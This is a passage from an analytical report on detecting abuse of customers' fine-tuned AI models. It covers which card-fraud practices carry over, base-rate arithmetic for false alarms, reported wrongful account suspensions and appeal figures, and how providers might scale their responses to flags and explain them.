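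Phoning the customer, as card-fraud investigators do, doesn't transfer well either. It works for cards because the person who answers is usually the victim and knows whether they made the payment. A customer whose key has been stolen can answer just as quickly, but asking is of little use when the customer is the abuser, as with safety alerts sent to customers.

The data are also harder to interpret than payment records. A payment record has a few fields, such as the shop, the amount and the time, and £900 means the same thing in every record. A prompt can mean almost anything, and the provider has to turn it into a category, a summary or an embedding before comparing it with others. Each of these loses information. Even the full text of a payment reminder doesn't show whether the debt is real.

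A card normally belongs to one person, so a sudden change in its use can be a sign of fraud. But one abusive end user is hard to notice in a business customer's combined traffic. If one of 5,000 equally active users starts writing scam messages, only 0.02% of the requests change. With safety identifiers, the provider could examine each user separately, much as investigators examine all of a card's recent payments.

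Finally, businesses share infrastructure for ordinary reasons. Agencies pay for several clients with one card, and resellers send many customers' requests through the same servers. Even on Facebook, Cao and colleagues found a few network addresses that more than 100,000 people used in one day. Timing is also weaker evidence. SynchroTrap works because real people do things at different times, but software runs on schedules, and thousands of unrelated companies start their jobs at midnight.

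### Which practices carry over

| Practice | Use for custom models |
|---|---|
| Fast blocking rules, then scores, then human review | Carries over, with automatic blocking only for clear cases |
| Peer-group baselines | Carry over where enough similar models exist |
| Training on investigators' decisions | Carries over, but labels build up slowly |
| Graphs of shared cards, files and devices | Carry over as a way to find common owners, not to prove abuse |
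| Limited, reversible penalties | Carry over, especially when the owner may be a victim |
| Treating undisputed activity as honest | Does not carry over |
| Asking the account holder | Works for stolen keys, but not when the owner is the abuser |
| Acting only on groups of 200 or more accounts | Does not carry over, because most groups would be smaller |

Investigators' decisions should be even more useful to a model provider than to a card company, since the provider has few other labels. But the provider would have far fewer of these decisions. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained their classifier on 1,500 checks, from 15 days at 100 cards a day. A team that fully investigated five custom models a week would need almost six years to do as many. Until then, a provider would probably do better to have investigators revise the written rules after each case, as card companies also do, than to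 retrain a classifier every night.

A provider also needs to check some unflagged models at random. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this unrealistic for card companies, because each random check takes time from a more suspicious case and investigators would ignore the request. Card companies can skip these checks because customer disputes eventually reveal much of the fraud they missed. But a provider that reviews only flagged models will never learn about the kinds of abuse its detectors overlook, and its labels will keep reflecting only what those detectors already look for.

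The FRAUDAR study offers a good way to do these checks. The provider could reserve ten of every 100 reviews for randomly chosen unflagged models and mix them in with the flagged ones without telling reviewers which are which. Besides finding missed abuse, this would show how often reviewers call a model abusive when no detector has flagged it. In the Twitter study, 57% of flagged accounts met the study's criteria, but so did a quarter of similar unflagged accounts, which makes the 57% considerably less impressive.

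## False alarms: the arithmetic and the reported cases

A provider can learn little from a flag unless it also knows roughly how rare abuse is. Nobody has published that figure for custom models, so the examples below use invented numbers. The reported cases are real, but only one concerns a fine-tuned model.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Bayes' rule is a theorem for reasoning from evidence back to its likely cause. Applied to a monitor, it gives:

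precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Precision is the share of flagged models that are abusive. Suppose a provider hosts 100,000 custom models, of which 50 are abusive, and its monitor catches 90% of abusive models with a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 45 abusive models and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so its precision is 4.3%. Catching all 50 abusive models would raise precision only to 4.8%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 31%.

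| Abusive models among 100,000 | Precision at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 4.3% | 31% |
| 50 | 4.3% | 31% | 82% |
| 500 | 31% | 82% | 98% |

The provider could estimate the base rate by reviewing models at random, but if 50 in 100,000 were abusive, it would find on average only one abusive model in every 2,000 reviews.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same reasoning to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson's example was a small office whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. Even a detector that caught both would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and its precision would be about 2%. Most usage-pattern monitoring flags anything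 unusual, and all the published results Axelsson found for detectors of that kind had false alarm rates at least ten times too high.

Axelsson's strict standard would not be enough for a large model provider that tested every request. If each of the 100,000 models received 1,000 requests a day, one false alarm per 100,000 requests would still mean 1,000 false alarms a day. Making one decision per model, based on many requests, is better.

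The same arithmetic applies to the one error rate that researchers have measured on fine-tuned models. At the 1% setting, Egler and colleagues' auditor flagged about 90 audits of abusive models and one audit of an honest model. That is a precision of 99%, but most of the models they tested were abusive. Among the 100,000 models in the example, the same auditor would flag about 28 abusive models and 1,000 honest ones, a precision of 2.7%.

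Low precision can also make the people who check alarms stop trusting them. Axelsson cites studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. Burglars have long known to test an alarm during working hours, when guards are used to hearing it go off by mistake. Someone planning to abuse a custom model could likewise start in December, when shops' traffic is already setting off volume alarms.

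### Testing every week

A monitor normally runs more than once. If it tests each model weekly with a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent, an honest customer with one model has a 41% chance (1 − 0.99⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year. With a 0.1% rate, the chance is about 5%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. At the opposite extreme, the monitor might flag the same 1,000 models from honest customers every week because those customers' ordinary work is unusual. Those customers, 1% of all honest customers, would each have 52 false alarms a year, and the rest would have none.

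Waiting for a second flag helps if errors are independent from week to week. Requiring flags in two successive weeks would then leave about 40 abusive models and 10 legitimate ones, a precision of 80%. If the same models are flagged every week, the second flag rules out none of them and precision stays near 4%. In that case, the provider would do better to look for a different kind of evidence, such as a payment card shared with a customer it has already banned.

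### Honest customers who look abnormal

Persistent false alarms are most likely for customers whose work resembles abuse. A content-moderation team might fine-tune a model to label threats and racial slurs, which would fill its training file and appear in nearly every request. Its usage would therefore look abusive every week when compared with the average customer's. Anthropic's filters had a milder version of this problem when they over-flagged whole groups of harmless conversations.

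Security firms have the same problem, and some measurements exist, though for an ordinary model rather than a customer fine-tuned one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports tests of a monitor for a coding model on deliberately difficult examples. The monitor caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts with a precision of 37.1%, and 88.8% of the risky answers with a precision of 24.1%. OpenAI accepted more false alarms in order to catch more dangerous requests. Precision in everyday use could be higher or lower, since ordinary requests are easier to judge but far fewer of them are dangerous.

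*Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists defensive work that triggered warnings in OpenAI's coding tool, such as reviewing how a system stores its passwords and keys, and assessing a known flaw in a software component. If a security firm trained a custom model for these jobs, nearly all the requests to it would be of this kind.

Researchers can look suspicious because they study harmful things. One of Egler and colleagues' five benign models was trained on insecure code written for teaching, which could be misused. They also point out that even ordinary training data can weaken a model's refusals. The auditor may then be right that the model has become less safe but wrong to suspect the customer, who needs advice on the training file more than a ban.

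Other honest customers stand out only at certain times. A tax adviser's model may be nearly idle until the filing deadline approaches, and a recipe app may gain a year's worth of users overnight after a mention on television. A provider can anticipate the tax season from the previous year's traffic or from other tax models, but neither would predict the recipe app's surge. Heavy automated use can also look abnormal when it is merely expensive. In Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), an Anthropic employee says the company didn't build its subscriptions for the usage patterns of third-party agent tools.

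### Reported cases

In the case closest to a wrongful flag on a custom model, the customer only worried about being flagged. In *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the customer describes running every training prompt, and later every user's input, through OpenAI's moderation filter. The fine-tuned model still produced violent or discriminatory text in about 1% to 2% of its answers. The customer blocked these answers before users saw them but feared that the answers still put the account at risk. Another forum member replied that checking both inputs and outputs in good faith was enough.

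The post doesn't mention any penalty, but the fear is understandable. At 1,000 requests a day, that error rate would produce 300 to 600 violations a month. A monitor that only counted violations would rank this careful customer as far more suspicious than someone who sent 50 scam messages. It would be fairer if it also recorded whether the prompts asked for such text.

Another case involves fine-tuning, but with an ordinary Claude account. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a complaint by Jiahao Shao, a doctoral student in Hong Kong. Shao used an open model to generate training examples for another model, and used Claude to submit the jobs and analyse the results. According to Shao, Anthropic then moved him to an older model, ended his sessions and blocked work related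 to fine-tuning.

Anthropic had not commented, so the case rests on Shao's account alone and the reason for the restrictions is unknown. Automated requests about training data look much like distillation, but if the account is accurate, another model wrote the training examples in this case. A provider could learn that only by reading the requests.

The best-documented wrongful suspension involved Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 of Belo's accounts, citing a policy violation without identifying it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo regained access after 15 hours and that the suspension was attributed to a false positive. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* gives the same explanation. Neither article identifies the signal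 that caused the error, so the signal may not have involved usage patterns.

That same month, Anthropic suspended the account of Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent tool OpenClaw, for "suspicious" activity. It reinstated the account within hours, after his post about the suspension went viral, according to dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude*.

Customers with smaller audiences may fare worse. In *Account Deactivated*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber of more than three years reports that OpenAI deactivated their account on 9 July 2026 and rejected their appeal without explanation. The account held more than 30 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with special instructions, not fine-tuned models. Outsiders can't tell whether the ban was wrong, since a guilty customer could write the same post.

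These cases show that honest customers can lose access suddenly and that the consequences can be serious. They don't show how often this happens, because people with a following are more likely to make the news and some wrongly banned customers never complain.

### Appeals and reversals

Anthropic's official figures cover many more accounts. Its *Platform Security* (2025) gives totals for late 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives them for the first half of 2026. The campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces Anthropic's figures for late 2025.

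| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, there were more than 16 times as many. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising them.

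About 97% of banned account holders didn't appeal, so the last column can't be read as an error rate. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been wrong. That estimate is probably too high, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But counting only the 42,000 reversals would leave out honest people who gave up or whose appeals failed. Calculating the false positive rate would also require the total number of honest accounts.

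The figures also don't separate businesses from individuals, let alone custom models from ordinary ones. Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, don't help with this. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only parts of its Claude.ai chat service. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and several related services but doesn't list the API. It also counts warnings as suspensions.

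Social media companies reverse more of their decisions. The European Commission reports that users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Many of those decisions concerned single posts, which are easier to reconsider than a month of traffic. Users can also take some disputes to an outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews account suspensions on platforms including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists no AI provider among the services the centre covers.

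### Matching the response to the evidence

What a provider should do about a flag depends on its precision and on what each mistake costs. Suppose each abusive model would cause $50,000 of harm if it kept running, while a wrongful suspension costs an honest business $20,000. If the provider suspended every model flagged at the 1% setting, it would prevent $2.25 million of harm and cause about $20 million. Suspension breaks even when:

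precision = cost of a wrongful suspension / (cost of a wrongful suspension + harm prevented by a correct one)

Here that is 29%. Precision at the 0.1% setting is just above this, at 31%, but the provider would shut down 100 honest businesses to stop 45 abusive ones. Reviewing the models first is better at either setting. If a review costs $200, checking all 1,045 models flagged at the 1% setting would cost about $209,000. The reviews would prevent most of the same harm if the reviewers can recognise abuse.

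Reviewers' time is the main constraint. A team that fully investigated five models a week would need four years to get through 1,045, so most flags can receive only a quick look. Reviewers can start by comparing a few requests with the training file, which they can do without the customer noticing.

If the requests remain ambiguous, the provider can ask the customer about them. An honest security firm can produce a contract with the company whose systems it is testing. But asking would also alert a dishonest firm that the provider is watching it, so asking is less suitable when the provider suspects serious crime and needs time to collect evidence.

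A rate limit caps the damage while the review continues. Holding a model to its usual volume would stop a sudden flood of fake reviews but not a small fraud, and it could badly hurt a toy shop during the December rush. Suspension should normally wait until a person has confirmed the abuse, unless the potential harm is very serious. If the abuse could cause $5 million of harm, the break-even precision falls to 0.4%, which may justify a short suspension on weak evidence if a reviewer looks at the case immediately.

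Providers already use some of these steps on ordinary accounts. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI can warn a customer, restrict access to advanced security capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It calls enforcement against whole accounts "relatively coarse-grained". Security professionals can keep those capabilities by verifying their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. A similar check before fine-tuning would suit customers in sensitive trades, because the provider could verify who they are before the first alarm.

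A milder response is to send suspicious requests to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a plan to apply most such checks to individual requests instead of whole accounts, so a security firm would occasionally get a weaker answer but keep access to the better model. Because each false alarm does less harm, the provider can also tolerate more of them. When Anthropic restored its Fable 5 model in July 2026, it used a stricter classifier that would wrongly flag more routine coding, according to UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. An older model still answered the flagged requests.

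This works less well for a custom model, because no weaker substitute has the customer's fine-tuning. If the provider sent requests to the base model instead, an insurer's claims might come back in the wrong format and break the software that reads them.

### Should the provider explain a flag?

Explaining a flag can help abusers. If a provider tells a fraudster that it linked ten accounts through one payment card, the fraudster will use ten cards next time. OpenAI left some details of its safeguards out of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card because attackers might use them. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) states OpenAI's general policy that it "may" give a customer reasons.

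But an honest customer can't contest an accusation without knowing what it is. If Anthropic had identified the rule Belo had allegedly broken and the date, Belo could have searched its employees' conversations for a misunderstanding. Without those details, it could only insist on its innocence, which a guilty company would also do. An appeal without new information gives reviewers little reason to change their minds, so the provider loses a chance to discover its own errors. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher and colleagues, 2022) argues that security researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as successful detections.

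When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing advanced AI in ways that users could not see. The measure targeted rival laboratories, especially in China, but AI researchers elsewhere complained that the system was silently downgrading them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* that the hidden enforcement lasted barely two days.

How much an explanation reveals about the detector depends on the signal. Customers already know their own prompts, so naming the category of harm, the model and the dates reveals little. The exact alarm level and the details that link accounts are more sensitive, and the provider can withhold them. Microsoft already emails customers after it confirms abuse and usually lets them respond.

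API customers also need to know which of their models led to a warning. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on violations across the entire account. If a company that offers fine-tuning had a similar rule, a customer with 12 custom models might have to search all of them for the one that produced the violations.

If the evidence is too sensitive to share with the customer, an independent reviewer could examine it in confidence. The customer still wouldn't know everything, but someone other than the provider would have checked the decision.
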